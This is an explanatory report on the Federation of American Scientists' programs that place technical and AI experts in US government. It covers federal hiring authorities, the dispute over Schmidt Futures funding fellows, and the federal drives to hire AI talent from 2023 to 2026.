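# The Federation of American Scientists and AI expertise in the US government

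## How the FAS Talent Hub places experts in government

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is a nonprofit science policy organization in Washington, D.C. Scientists who had helped develop the atomic bomb founded it as the Federation of Atomic Scientists on November 30, 1945, nearly four months after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It took its present name when researchers from other disciplines joined. FAS still studies nuclear weapons, but its mission now also includes innovation and science advice for government, according to the Scoville Fellowship's *Federation of American Scientists*, a short profile of the organization. In recent years FAS has argued that government cannot oversee artificial intelligence (AI) without its own technical staff, and it has recruited some experts for agencies.

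That recruiting grew out of the Day One Project, which FAS launched in January 2020 to prepare policy proposals and people for the next presidential term. FAS set up the Talent Hub within the project in 2021, with backers including Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The Hub advises agencies on hiring and runs the Impact Fellowship, which places fellows in agencies temporarily to work beside career staff. FAS calls each placement a "tour of service". It dates the fellowship's launch to March 2021 in *I've always been around people who make a living by caring*, an interview with the first fellow.

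### Why agencies look beyond the competitive service

An agency that wants a specialist in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, would ordinarily hire through the competitive service, which includes more than two-thirds of federal jobs. The agency advertises the job, screens applicants against minimum qualifications, gives preference to veterans, and tests candidates on criteria related to the work. This process is meant to select people for competence rather than connections.

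Competitive federal hiring is slow. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford study of temporary assignments into federal agencies, reports that the average competitive hire in 2017 took 106 days, compared with a government goal of 80 and a private-sector average of about 33. More than half of the searches that use a competitive examination end without a hire. Agencies also rely on multiple-choice questions and ratings of competencies that may have little to do with the skills a job needs. Applicants from industry have to turn a one- or two-page resume into a much longer federal one.

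Those averages cover all competitive hiring, and Cui and colleagues give no separate figure for AI posts. Pay is the problem that most affects machine learning hiring. Most white-collar federal workers are paid on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades and had a top base rate of $152,771 in 2023. A new employee's starting grade depends partly on formal credentials. Cui and colleagues cite an example from the National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body, in which a 19-year-old developer with a proven record in AI competitions can enter government only at grade 7.

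Agencies can already hire faster within the competitive service. Direct-hire authority lets them skip much of the usual procedure when candidates are scarce or the need is critical, and by 2018 more than a quarter of new competitive hires were made this way. Government-wide authority exists for information technology, science and engineering, and cybersecurity, according to the Federation of American Scientists' guide for agencies, *Flexible Hiring Resources for Federal Managers* (2023). Direct-hire authority does not by itself change pay.

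The excepted service is the other large category of federal employment. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Excepted Service* defines it as the jobs that a statute, the president or the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, has exempted from competitive procedures. Its share of executive branch employment rose from 19.1% in 1995 to 29.7% in 2015. Hiring is generally faster there, though many of the jobs use the same pay scale and congressional limits on staff numbers still apply. One part of it, Schedule A, covers work for which competitive examination is impracticable, such as that of lawyers and chaplains. Paragraph (r) of that schedule, called "Schedule A(r)", covers fellowships that draw on a limited pool of applicants, including exchanges that bring in practitioners from the private sector.

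Agencies can also borrow people under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA), which allows temporary assignments between the federal government and states, universities, nonprofits and similar bodies. Congress meant the act mainly to strengthen state and local government, and in the early years federal experts went out to help. After 1975 the assignments mostly brought people into federal agencies instead, and by the late 1980s nearly nine in ten of those people were academics. According to Cui and colleagues, IPA assignees filled almost one in eight full-time positions at the National Science Foundation in 2022, and one of President Biden's National AI Directors served on an IPA agreement.

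The practice predates FAS, which offers recruiting, help with paperwork and sometimes money, on the theory that most agencies do not know how to use the law and most experts have never heard of it. There is some evidence that people will apply if asked. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a federal team that tests whether government programs work, received more than 500 applications for five IPA positions in 2020. But those positions were for policy evaluators, who probably face a smaller pay gap than machine-learning engineers.

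### From request to return

A placement starts when a federal employee submits an opening through *People are Policy*, the Talent Hub's web page. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) then considers the opening for a fully or partially funded fellowship. If FAS declines, the agency must find the money or another sponsor, so FAS has a say in which gaps get filled. The agency manager who wants the fellow defines the skills, drafts a job description and makes the case to the human resources office for a particular legal route.

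The choice of route depends largely on where the expert works now. *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the lending organization to be a government, a university, a federally funded research center or another qualifying organization, and the expert to have held a career position there for at least 90 days. Companies do not qualify, so a technology firm cannot lend an engineer to an agency, and a qualifying nonprofit that hires the engineer into a career position must wait at least 90 days before doing so. Schedule A(r) suits such a person better because the agency appoints the fellow directly, though it must still apply veterans' preference.

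Staff ceilings are one reason agencies like the IPA. An expert on detail remains the lender's employee and does not count toward the agency's ceiling. A Schedule A(r) appointee does count, according to the Truman Foundation's *Hiring Authority*, a notice for employers interested in hosting the foundation's scholars. However, OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the official guidance on assignments, states that using an IPA assignment to get around a limit on staff numbers is contrary to the spirit of the program.

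An IPA assignment can be a detail or a temporary federal appointment, and details are far more common. The ethics rules are nearly the same for both. In the memo *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary*, Cusick (2006), the director of the Office of Government Ethics, reminded agencies that all of the executive branch's Standards of Ethical Conduct apply to people on detail. The table compares the IPA with Schedule A(r). Its entries follow OPM's guidance and the two regulations, but the Schedule A(r) paragraph has no rule on pay or ethics, so the Schedule A(r) entries on those topics are based on the fellow's status as a federal employee and on a template agreement in FAS's guide.

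| | IPA assignment | Schedule A(r) appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs the fellow | The home organization for most purposes on a detail; the agency on a temporary appointment | The agency |
| Who pays | Agency and home organization negotiate; the agency may bear all, some or none of the cost | No rule in the regulation; under FAS's template, the outside organization pays everything |
| Maximum length | Two years, plus up to two more if the parties agree | Four years |
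| Ethics rules | Federal conflict-of-interest statutes and the Standards of Ethical Conduct | The rules for federal employees generally |

Before an IPA assignment, the agency must certify that a nonprofit lending an expert is eligible, which means reading its articles of incorporation, bylaws and proof of tax status. Other federal agencies can then use that certification. The expert, the agency and the lender sign a written agreement before work begins. It covers the goals of the assignment, the division of costs, the conflict-of-interest laws and how the expert will use the experience afterward. The agency's personnel office and lawyers usually review the agreement, but OPM does not have to approve it.

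For Schedule A(r), the agency and the outside organization sign a memorandum of understanding. In FAS's template, the organization selects the fellow, the agency makes the appointment, and the two agree on a supervisor. The organization may ask that supervisor for a performance evaluation. The agency gives up any claim against the organization over what the fellow does in the job.

The rule of thumb on money, in OPM's guidance, is that whichever side benefits more from an IPA assignment should bear the larger share, with exceptions where an organization cannot afford it. An agency that pays in full may still save. The General Services Administration, which houses the Office of Evaluation Sciences, told Cui and colleagues that it reimburses academics at $125,000 to $175,000 a year. That works out at roughly $62 to $88 an hour, against an average of $239 for contractors on similar evaluation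 work. (A contractor's rate has to cover overhead as well, so the real gap is likely smaller.)

An agency saves more when it pays none of a fellow's salary, but this arrangement is unusual because federal law generally bars government employees from taking an outside salary for their government work. Cui and colleagues explain that IPA cost-sharing is lawful because the act provides for it. That reasoning does not by itself cover a Schedule A(r) fellow whose whole salary comes from an outside organization.

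During the term, the fellow follows the agency's rules and usually its working hours. FAS told agencies in its guide that, according to OPM, an IPA assignee may supervise federal employees. OPM's current guidance is narrower. It allows an assignee to lead a project, assign work and set deadlines, but not to rate, reward or discipline federal staff. Agencies' own policies on supervision have also differed.

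Either the agency or the expert's home employer can end an IPA assignment at any time, with 30 days' notice where possible, and it ends automatically if the expert leaves that employer. Experts who stay with their home employer return to their old job or a comparable one when the assignment ends. OPM tells agencies not to offer assignees permanent appointments. A Schedule A(r) fellow has no guaranteed job to return to and no right to further federal employment, and the agency cannot convert the fellow to another position without competition. Under either arrangement, the agency gets a specialist for at most four years. To keep one longer, it has to use the hiring system it was trying to avoid by taking on a fellow, unless the fellow has taught the permanent staff enough to manage alone.

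### The first fellow and a state AI director

John Whitmer, the first Impact Fellow to serve in the federal government, had spent more than 20 years in education technology when he joined the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the Department of Education. He worked for the institute's director. Before the release of ChatGPT, one of his tasks was to evaluate whether AI could score the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test of what American students know. He also searched the department's data for evidence on tutoring and on ways to help students catch up after the pandemic.

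The results Whitmer reports from his fellowship are mostly things he learned. He told the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) that he had found "pockets of innovation where you might least expect it" and that the barriers to change were real but often grew out of a wish to prevent harm. He does not say whether the institute adopted automated scoring or what his evaluation concluded. His account helps explain why agencies move slowly, but it is weak evidence that a fellow changed something. It also comes from an interview that FAS published to mark its own eightieth anniversary.

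The second example is a job that FAS was still advertising in 2026. In the December 2025 version of the listing, *AI/ML Engineering Director Fellow*, FAS sought an engineer to spend 24 months in the information technology department of an unnamed state government, at $164,000 a year. The director would find useful ways for the state to experiment with AI, remove technical and procedural obstacles, and put systems into use, for instance to speed up permits or replace aging software. Candidates needed five to seven years of experience leading engineers.

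The later version of *AI/ML Engineering Director Fellow*, from April 2026, was more specific about the job. FAS described a new AI Innovation Lab that the director would help design, office hours for agencies, and a program to take agencies' first AI projects from idea to deployment. It listed the post as a full-time FAS staff position. A month later, *AI/ML Engineering Director Fellow (Contract)* offered the same term and rate, but the fellow would be a contractor. FAS did not say in any of the three notices whether the state, a donor or FAS would ultimately pay for the post.

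State placements work differently from federal ones. An IPA assignment needs a federal agency on one side, and Schedule A(r) is an authority for federal jobs, so FAS, as a nonprofit, cannot use either to place a fellow in a state department. It has to employ or contract with the person directly. The fellow's obligations then come from that contract and from state law, and the federal limits in the table do not apply.

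FAS has also changed how it describes the program. The Talent Hub's page offers service "in the federal government," while the 2025 notice lists federal and state governments, and the 2026 notices list states first. This suggests that FAS now sees state governments as a regular place for fellows to serve, but a single vacancy is not enough to show that states have displaced federal agencies. FAS gives no reason for the change.

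Both examples also concern government's own use of AI. Whitmer evaluated a tool for grading tests, and the state director will build and deploy systems for public services. Neither job involves inspecting AI companies or enforcing rules against them. The state post does call for some skills that inspectors would also need, such as testing AI systems and monitoring them after release, but speeding up adoption is a different task from looking for faults.

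### How many fellows, and to what effect

The only detailed public count of placements comes from a critic, the watchdog Tech Transparency Project. Its December 2022 report, *Eric Schmidt's Expanding Influence Apparatus*, cites FAS's annual report for 10 placements in 2021. It also lists at least 24 people, 22 from a later FAS roster and two whose names FAS had removed. The 10 and the 22 may overlap, so they can't simply be added. The watchdog set out to show Schmidt's influence, but its numbers rest on FAS's own publications and archived web pages, and there is no obvious reason to doubt them. FAS gives no later total in the Whitmer interview or in its 2025 and 2026 job notices.

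The record also does not show how many of the 24 fellows held AI posts. Whitmer held one, and another fellow went to US Citizenship and Immigration Services to work on AI-related immigration policy. At least six went to the Department of Energy to work on clean energy, so in its first two years the fellowship was a general science and technology program in which AI was a minor subject.

In these accounts, neither FAS nor the Tech Transparency Project cites a published evaluation of what the fellows changed. A useful evaluation would follow the projects after the fellows left and check whether agencies had kept the systems running, hired permanent specialists or let the work lapse.

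## The dispute over who paid for the fellows

The Talent Hub's funding became a public issue on March 28, 2022, when Politico published Alex Thompson's *A Google billionaire's fingerprints are all over Biden's science office*. The article was about the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. According to a summary in Becker's Hospital Review, *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden’s Science and Technology Office*, more than a dozen OSTP employees had been associates of Eric Schmidt, and Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salaries of two.

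One of the two was Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. The most direct evidence in the dispute is an internal email about him from August 2021, which Politico obtained. In it, Elaine Ho, then OSTP's deputy chief of staff for workforce, wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source for Marc" and that he would join as a "Day One" fellow of FAS. Senator Chuck Grassley (2023) quoted the email in a letter to OSTP. Aidinoff's fellowship ended after six weeks, when he became acting chief of staff.

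OSTP's lawyers urged another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship funded by Schmidt Futures, according to *Playing Both Sides*, Winters's (2022) analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Rachel Wallace, then the office's general counsel, later filed a whistleblower complaint about potential conflicts of interest. The Tech Transparency Project describes the complaint but does not report its outcome.

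### How the money reached the fellows

Schmidt Futures could not have lent Aidinoff to the White House directly, because a Delaware limited liability company called Futures Action Network operated it, and companies cannot make IPA assignments. Schmidt Futures' chief innovation officer, Tom Kalil, said in a 2019 podcast interview that for-profit companies could not sponsor IPA fellows, and he called the program "very underappreciated", according to the Tech Transparency Project. As a nonprofit, FAS could take money from Schmidt Futures through the Day One Project, pay a fellow and lend that fellow to an agency.

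An agency that certifies an organization to lend staff to the government does not have to ask who the organization's donors are. A company can therefore help pay for an assignment that it could not make itself by donating to an eligible nonprofit. The Tech Transparency Project called the arrangement "byzantine". But donating to a charity that runs fellowships is also ordinary philanthropy, and many wealthy families give through limited liability companies.

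### From two fellows to two dozen

The dispute had concerned one office until December 20, 2022, when the Tech Transparency Project reported at least 24 fellows at agencies including the Departments of Agriculture, Education, Energy and Transportation. Two days later Politico published a second article by Thompson, *Ex-Google boss helps fund dozens of jobs in Biden's administration*, which put the number of officials at more than two dozen.

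Schmidt Futures was one of more than 20 funders, and no funder provided as much as 30 percent of the money, according to Politico. So Schmidt did not pay two dozen salaries by himself, though the headline is easy to read that way. If every fellow cost the same, a donor just under 30 percent would have covered the equivalent of about seven of the 24, which would still be a lot for one technology investor. Schmidt Futures' exact share is hard to establish from outside, partly because, as a for-profit company, it did not have to report its grantees to the tax authorities.

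People sometimes linked a fellow to a particular donor, although no fellow should be tied to a single donor if donors pool their money. Ho linked Aidinoff to a donor in an email. Professional listings described John Whitmer, the fellow at the Department of Education, as a "Schmidt Impact Fellow", and he also advised Schmidt Futures. Politico reported that White House officials sometimes saw FAS and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable sources of funding for jobs.

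The Tech Transparency Project also found a fellow at the General Services Administration who was an associate product manager at Schmidt Futures during the fellowship. FAS listed this person on its website on March 23, 2022, and had removed them by March 29, the day after Politico's first article. The watchdog concluded that FAS appeared to have concealed the connection. The dates are consistent with concealment but do not prove a motive. FAS also removed another fellow's name between late May and July, though the watchdog knew of no connection between that person and Schmidt.

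The Tech Transparency Project also made a weaker charge, that Schmidt Futures understated its role by describing itself as one of 20 contributors. An article in *Issues in Science and Technology* credited Schmidt Futures with leading the effort to set up the Day One Project, and two of its executives spoke at the launch. But Schmidt Futures was describing the Talent Hub's fund, which FAS created in 2021, a year after the Day One Project. It could have led the effort to start the project and still been one of 20 contributors to the fund.

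### A donor with a stake in AI

The main objection is that Schmidt was helping to staff offices that shape AI policy while he held investments in AI companies. They included Rebellion Defense, which builds AI for the military, and Abacus.AI, a machine-learning company. He was also a founding investor in Sandbox AQ, an AI and quantum technology company spun out of Google's parent, Alphabet. Meanwhile, OSTP was working on discrimination by algorithms, and new rules on this could cost AI companies money.

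The Tech Transparency Project tried to connect particular fellows with Schmidt's investments. For example, Rebellion Defense appeared to have contracts with the immigration agency where one fellow worked on AI, and Schmidt had invested in several clean energy startups while fellows worked on clean energy at the Department of Energy. The watchdog did not identify any decision by these fellows that benefited one of his companies. His portfolio was also so broad that almost any fellow in science or technology would have worked in a field related to one of his investments, so the matches are poor evidence of a plan. They do support a concern about conflicts of interest, because a conflict exists even if nobody acts on it.

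Winters was more concerned with the direction of policy. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body whose members included executives of companies that compete for defense contracts. Winters thought the commission pushed for more spending on AI research and development but made no specific recommendations to Congress for protecting individuals from harm. Winters wanted Congress and the agencies to pay for AI accountability themselves, so that government would not depend on outside groups with conflicts of interest.

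Politico reported a narrower criticism from Alex Engler, who studied AI policy at the Brookings Institution. He said government can build up its AI capacity without limiting harmful uses of AI. This criticism could hold even if no one broke a rule or did Schmidt a favor. A donor who pays for engineers to help agencies adopt AI, but never for investigators, can affect what government is able to do without asking for anything in return. The AI fellowships known in detail fit that pattern, but there are too few to show what donors preferred.

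### The firewall

Schmidt Futures replied to Politico's first article the day it appeared. Its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) denied any undue influence and said Politico had misrepresented Schmidt Futures' relationship with OSTP. According to the statement, a neutral party distributed the Talent Hub's money to agencies according to need, Schmidt Futures had no control over specific appointments, policies or agencies, and OSTP kept full discretion over whom it hired. Schmidt Futures added that the government had used pooled philanthropic money to staff agencies for more than 25 years, and that the 1976 law creating OSTP urges its director to draw on the services and personnel of private organizations.

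FAS told Politico that it kept a firewall between donors and placements, and that agencies alone chose the roles and the people. Ho's email fits at least part of this account. She wrote that the Energy Department had secured the money, which suggests that officials chose Aidinoff first and then looked for someone to pay him. But a White House official could name the donor behind one of the fellows, which is odd if the firewall was meant to keep donors and individual fellows apart.

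The claim that agencies alone made the choices is also not fully accurate. FAS decides which openings to fund, and under its own Schedule A(r) template, the outside organization selects the fellow. A firewall against donors therefore protects an agency only to the extent that FAS is independent of those donors. An investigator would need the grant agreements and a list of the openings FAS turned down to test that independence.

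FAS and Schmidt had several people in common. Gilman Louie, the chair of the FAS board, had served on the AI commission under Schmidt and ran America's Frontier Fund, an investment fund that the Tech Transparency Project linked to Schmidt. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) announced in October that Louie would step down as chair at the end of the year. Kumar Garg, who was a senior director at Schmidt Futures when the Day One Project began and now runs Renaissance Philanthropy, will become interim chair in January 2027. These shared personnel do not show that Schmidt controlled FAS, but they cast doubt on the description of FAS as a "neutral party".

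### Lawful but still a conflict?

Neither the Tech Transparency Project nor Grassley accused FAS or Schmidt Futures of breaking a specific law. The IPA allows an outside lender to pay salaries, but the public accounts do not explain how FAS met the law's 90-day employment requirement for fellows it had recruited from elsewhere. Some fellows may have entered government by other routes, to which the requirement would not apply.

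Even a lawful placement could involve a conflict of interest that the usual checks would miss. For *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, asked four agencies how they screened people on IPA assignments. Officials said they looked for financial conflicts in the same way as for permanent employees. At NASA, for instance, ethics lawyers read each participant's financial disclosure report. That process can reveal that a fellow owns shares in an AI company, but it would not ordinarily reveal that a donor does, because the donor is neither the fellow nor the fellow's employer.

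### Grassley's letter

Grassley, then the top Republican on the Senate Budget Committee, wrote to ten agencies about the case on January 10, 2023, according to *Sen. Chuck Grassley Seeking Information on Science Fellows*, a newsletter item from COSSA, an association of social science organizations. OPM's guidance requires an IPA assignment to serve "a sound public purpose", and Grassley argued that serving the interests of corporations or their shareholders did not meet that requirement.

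He gave the agencies two weeks, until January 24, to answer six requests. He wanted lists of everyone on an IPA assignment and of those FAS paid in whole or in part. He also asked for the written agreements behind the assignments, all records that mentioned FAS or Schmidt, the agencies' communications with FAS and Schmidt Futures, and a description of how each agency checked for conflicts. The agreements would probably have been the most useful, since they should state who employed each fellow, who paid the fellow and what the fellow's job was.

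Grassley added no evidence. He took nearly all of his facts about FAS and Schmidt from Politico's two articles and described them as reported. He asked the agencies for proof, but there is no public record that any of them replied or that he reached a finding. The agencies may have answered privately, though they were under little pressure to do so because Democrats controlled the Senate. COSSA doubted at the time that the inquiry would get far.

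The case came up again in July 2024, when Senator Ted Cruz asked the Federal Trade Commission about its AI staff in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz suspected that agencies were using IPA assignments to carry out President Biden's executive order on AI. On the Schmidt case, he cited the same two Politico articles but no reply to Grassley, which suggests that the earlier inquiry had produced nothing he could use. Cruz concluded that large technology companies were influencing AI policy from the inside. The Schmidt case does not support such a broad claim, because the money came from the philanthropic venture of a former Google chief executive, not from Google.

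### No central count

Grassley had to ask the agencies one by one because OPM could not have given him a reliable list. In January 2022, two months before Politico's first article, GAO reported that OPM lacked complete data on IPA assignments. The Department of Energy told GAO that 53 people had come in on assignments between fiscal year 2016 and June 2019, but OPM's database listed one.

The gap in OPM's data came from a reporting rule. Agencies had to report people on temporary federal appointments, but not people on detail, who stay on their home employer's payroll. All four agencies in the audit used only details. OPM officials told GAO that they saw no need for regular reviews of the program, partly because their data showed that agencies rarely used it. Use appeared low partly because OPM did not collect figures on people on detail. Actual use was still modest, with people on IPA assignments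 making up less than 1 percent of the civilian workforce at each of the four agencies.

GAO made two recommendations. OPM accepted the first and agreed to clarify how far an outside assignee may supervise federal employees, which its current guidance does. It rejected the second, a process for collecting complete data on details under the program, saying that new reporting would burden agencies and might discourage them from participating. GAO replied that OPM could ask agencies for their figures at regular intervals, as GAO had done. About four years later, OPM still disagreed and planned no action, according to its *Appendix* on open audit recommendations.

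Without central records, the public learns about individual assignments mostly from leaks and records requests. Politico had internal emails. In a case that did not involve FAS, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used documents released under the Freedom of Information Act to show how a White House adviser had brought in a colleague from a Georgetown University research center. GAO asked for the number of people on detail, which would have helped only in part, because even a complete count would not have named the donors behind a nonprofit's fellows.

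## FAS and the federal drives to hire AI specialists

FAS had placed about two dozen fellows by the end of 2022, few of whom are known to have worked on AI. The government began a much larger effort on October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order included provisions on safety testing, civil rights and immigration, and called for a "national surge in AI talent" in government.

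The White House had 45 days to identify the skills agencies most needed to carry out the order and to use their existing regulatory powers against AI risks. It also had to convene a task force to speed up and track hiring. OPM had 60 days to review whether agencies needed direct-hire authority for AI jobs, and 90 days to organize a pooled-hiring action, in which several agencies fill jobs from one announcement. Agencies had to use every appropriate hiring route, including Schedule A(r), the authority for time-limited fellowships. The order set no target for the number of hires.

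### Counting the surge

Applications for AI jobs rose by an average of 288 percent in the month after the order, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). They rose 2,325 percent at the US Digital Service, a White House technology unit, but 176 percent at the US Digital Corps, an early-career fellowship. The task force compared applications with "previous cycles or periods" but did not publish the earlier totals, so some of the largest increases may have started from very small numbers. One person could also apply to several programs.

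The task force also reported that agencies had directly hired more than 150 people by March 31, 2024. Another 21 people joined as Presidential Innovation Fellows, who advise agencies for a year, and one joined the Digital Service, for a total of at least 172. All of them took "AI and AI-enabling" jobs, a category that includes data scientists and software engineers but also product managers, privacy lawyers and technical recruiters. The agencies, which reported their own numbers, planned to hire more than 500 others by September 2025 and said they needed at least 350 on top of that. The Defense Department, which the task force left out of the 500, planned to hire over 9,000 by fiscal year 2025, so it probably defined AI work much more loosely.

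OPM gave the last official figure in a fact sheet on November 12, 2024, crediting the surge with "onboarding over 250 AI Practitioners" in the past year. OPM did not define "practitioner", and people who have started work are not the same group as people who have been hired. If the figures are roughly comparable, hiring slowed from 172 people in the first five months to about 80 in the next seven. At that pace, the government would have fallen far short of the 750 hires projected for September 2025, a total given in Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*.

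Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who co-wrote *Governing by Assignment*, praised OPM for authorizing direct hire but warned that the surge could become a "talent blip", according to Stanford Law School. OPM was more than a year and a half late with work required by the AI in Government Act of 2020. Ho wanted a forecast of the AI workforce and an occupational series, the government's official category for a type of job. An agency can hire quickly without either, but it will have trouble planning budgets and careers for people it cannot easily count.

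### Advice from FAS

FAS endorsed the order on the day Biden signed it, in the statement *‘Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI’ is Necessary and Urgent* (2023). Its chief executive, Dan Correa, welcomed the attention to "nurturing the human minds behind these fields". He also said FAS did not think AI posed the kind of existential threat that atomic energy had. FAS listed building up the federal AI workforce among the order's main provisions but gave no advice on how to do it.

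That advice came from former officials. On November 2, the Federation of American Scientists (2023) announced four new senior fellows for its work on government capacity. Jennifer Pahlka had helped found the US Digital Service. Cristin Dorgelo and Kathy Stack had worked at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. Peter Bonner had led OPM's work on hiring staff for three large laws on infrastructure, climate and semiconductors.

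Bonner set out what the AI surge could learn from that experience in Government Executive's *Five Lessons for the coming AI talent surge*, a commentary from the week of the order:

- Agencies should choose team members who can solve problems across departments, and let them take a question straight to an assistant secretary.
- Everyone should work from shared dashboards of hiring needs and progress, which should also come to cover retention.
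- Agencies should be free to use different methods, as long as they share what works.
- Leaders should protect their teams from interference and stop shortcuts that would break merit rules.
- Agencies should use the tools they already have, such as direct hire, bonuses and shared candidate lists.

Most of this advice applies to any hiring drive. The infrastructure staff included engineers, scientists and contracting specialists. Bonner did not discuss how far government pay falls below what AI companies offer. The order already required pooled hiring and a library of position descriptions for data scientists, so later progress on those is not evidence that his advice had an effect.

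FAS's documented support for the surge was advice and advocacy. The task force's count of hires lists three federal fellowship programs and the agencies' own recruiting, but no Talent Hub placements. An agency that appointed an FAS fellow directly could have included that person in its total, but no known placement has a documented link to the surge. Faith Savaiano, who had helped launch and lead an FAS fellowship program, later joined the US Digital Service and worked on the order's workforce goals. In a 2025 biography of her, FAS said the program had by then placed more than 100 technical experts in government. That is much higher than the known figures for 2022, but FAS did not say how many worked on AI.

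### The dismissals of 2025

President Trump revoked the order after he returned to office in January 2025, but his administration kept many of the structures the order had set up or expanded, including chief AI officers, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. Most of the people hired in the surge soon lost their jobs, as Bennett (2025) describes in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, a TIME article based on interviews with former officials. Angelica Quirarte, who had helped recruit about 250 AI experts for the Biden administration, estimated that 10 percent of them, or about 25 people, were still in the federal government that April.

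Quirarte's figure is her own estimate, and she had resigned 23 days into the new administration. But several other former officials told Bennett that most of the group had left. The White House did not respond to his request for comment.

Many of the experts lost their jobs when the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, fired employees who were on probation or had fixed terms. Others left when Musk's team absorbed the US Digital Service and closed 18F, a technology office at the General Services Administration. The surge's hires were easier to remove because they were all new and because OPM had encouraged agencies to fill some posts with temporary appointments of up to four years. The surge turned out to be a blip, as Ho had feared, but mainly because a new administration dismissed people, which a workforce forecast would probably not have prevented.

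The administration still wanted AI specialists. In April 2025, OMB told agencies to recruit people with experience designing and deploying AI systems, experience that many of the dismissed staff had.

FAS responded by helping some former officials continue their work outside government. On June 11, 2025, FAS and Georgetown University announced fellowships for nine of them. Four went to Georgetown centers to work on competition policy, consumer protection and internet access. The other five joined a program for digital service experts and worked with FAS senior fellows on projects such as preserving federal datasets. Only two of the nine, Savaiano and Thushan Amarasiriwardena, had biographies that mentioned AI work connected with Biden's order. Amarasiriwardena, a former Google product leader, had worked on AI products for agencies such as the Internal Revenue Service.

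The other FAS program was a job board for scientists, engineers and technologists leaving federal service. Janani-Flores and Yohannes (2025) explained in *Innovation Ecosystem Job Board Launches to Connect Federal Talent to Opportunities* that it listed jobs with regional technology coalitions of universities, companies and nonprofits. People could also fill in a form, and the organizers would point out suitable profiles to the coalitions, a process they called "light-touch matching". They described the board as an experiment and asked users to report whether it worked. Neither program returned anyone to a federal job, so at best they kept expertise available for later.

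### How pooled hiring works

In December 2025, the administration started its own hiring drive, the US Tech Force. OPM wanted 1,000 people for the first class, mostly early-career technologists who would spend two years modernizing agencies' systems, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). OPM chose pooled hiring, which the Biden administration had also used.

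Suppose the Departments of Agriculture, Energy and the Treasury each need a data scientist at grade 12 of the General Schedule. If they hire separately, they post three announcements and screen three sets of applicants, and a candidate for all three jobs applies three times. In a pooled action, OPM or a lead agency posts one announcement and runs one assessment. Candidates who pass go on a shared certificate, a ranked list from which all three departments may hire. Once Agriculture has chosen someone, Energy and the Treasury can pick from the remaining candidates.

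A 2016 law allows agencies to share lists of qualified candidates. OPM has run a shared search for data scientists at grade 14, under direct-hire authority. According to OPM's *Cross-Government Hiring* (2025), the assessment consisted of a questionnaire, a transcript check and a structured resume review by subject experts. Agencies could then ask for access to the candidates who qualified.

### Why agencies do not use the lists

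The Federation of American Scientists' main critique of Tech Force is the 2026 essay *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, by a former OMB official who had worked on pooled hiring there. The author supports pooled hiring but thinks the government stops halfway. In the data scientist example, the three departments share a list of candidates, but each then interviews and makes offers separately, on its own schedule. Good candidates may wait months, and some drop off the list before getting an offer.

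Agencies also distrust screening they did not run. OPM's guidance requires an agency that uses another agency's list to check that the original criteria suit its own job. The author says this check tends to become a second screening. Some agencies screened candidates two or three times, which took more work than hiring separately would have.

Sometimes an agency asks to take part and then never hires. Its budget or priorities may change while OPM is recruiting, or it may not have planned for new staff. Some managers never learn that a list of candidates exists. The federal government has more than 200,000 hiring managers, and most hire very few people, so they have little reason to learn an unfamiliar process. A Treasury manager could spend weeks advertising for a data scientist while a list of qualified ones went unused.

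These are an insider's recollections, with few numbers. The Presidential Management Fellows program, in which OPM vetted candidates centrally and agencies decided whether to hire them, provides better evidence. On average, half of the finalists over the program's last ten years did not get a federal job, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. Agencies also had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, so slow coordination was not the only cause. The institute considered Tech Force closer to that program than to the smaller Digital Corps, in which the General Services Administration employed the fellows and matched them with agencies.

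### The repairs FAS proposes

The FAS proposal would require agencies to commit funded, named positions before OPM recruits anyone. An agency that joined but did not hire would have to explain why publicly to the President's Management Council. Departments would interview on the same days, and managers could make offers within 48 hours. The hiring software would also check for existing candidate lists, so a Treasury manager looking for a data scientist, for example, would see an existing list before drafting an announcement.

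For technical jobs, the author recommends the Subject Matter Expert Qualification Assessment (SME-QA). Experts in the field review every resume, then test the remaining candidates through interviews, coding exercises or written work. The usual questionnaires instead let applicants rate themselves as experts. Because SME-QA takes a lot of the experts' time, it makes sense to do it once for several agencies. Agencies that lend experts to the process should also find the results easier to trust.

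FAS points to the infrastructure hiring as evidence that a coordinated drive can work, but its figures vary. The essay gives roughly 5,000 hires, FAS's 2023 announcement gave more than 5,500, and Bonner wrote of more than 6,000. Bonner's figure is later, and he described the work as still under way, which may explain part of the difference. More importantly, these totals do not show how many people agencies hired from shared lists. The essay gives one clear example, in which the Department of Agriculture hired 39 human resources specialists from a single certificate. The author also describes plenty of duplicated work and slow agencies in the same period, so the total is weak evidence for pooled hiring.

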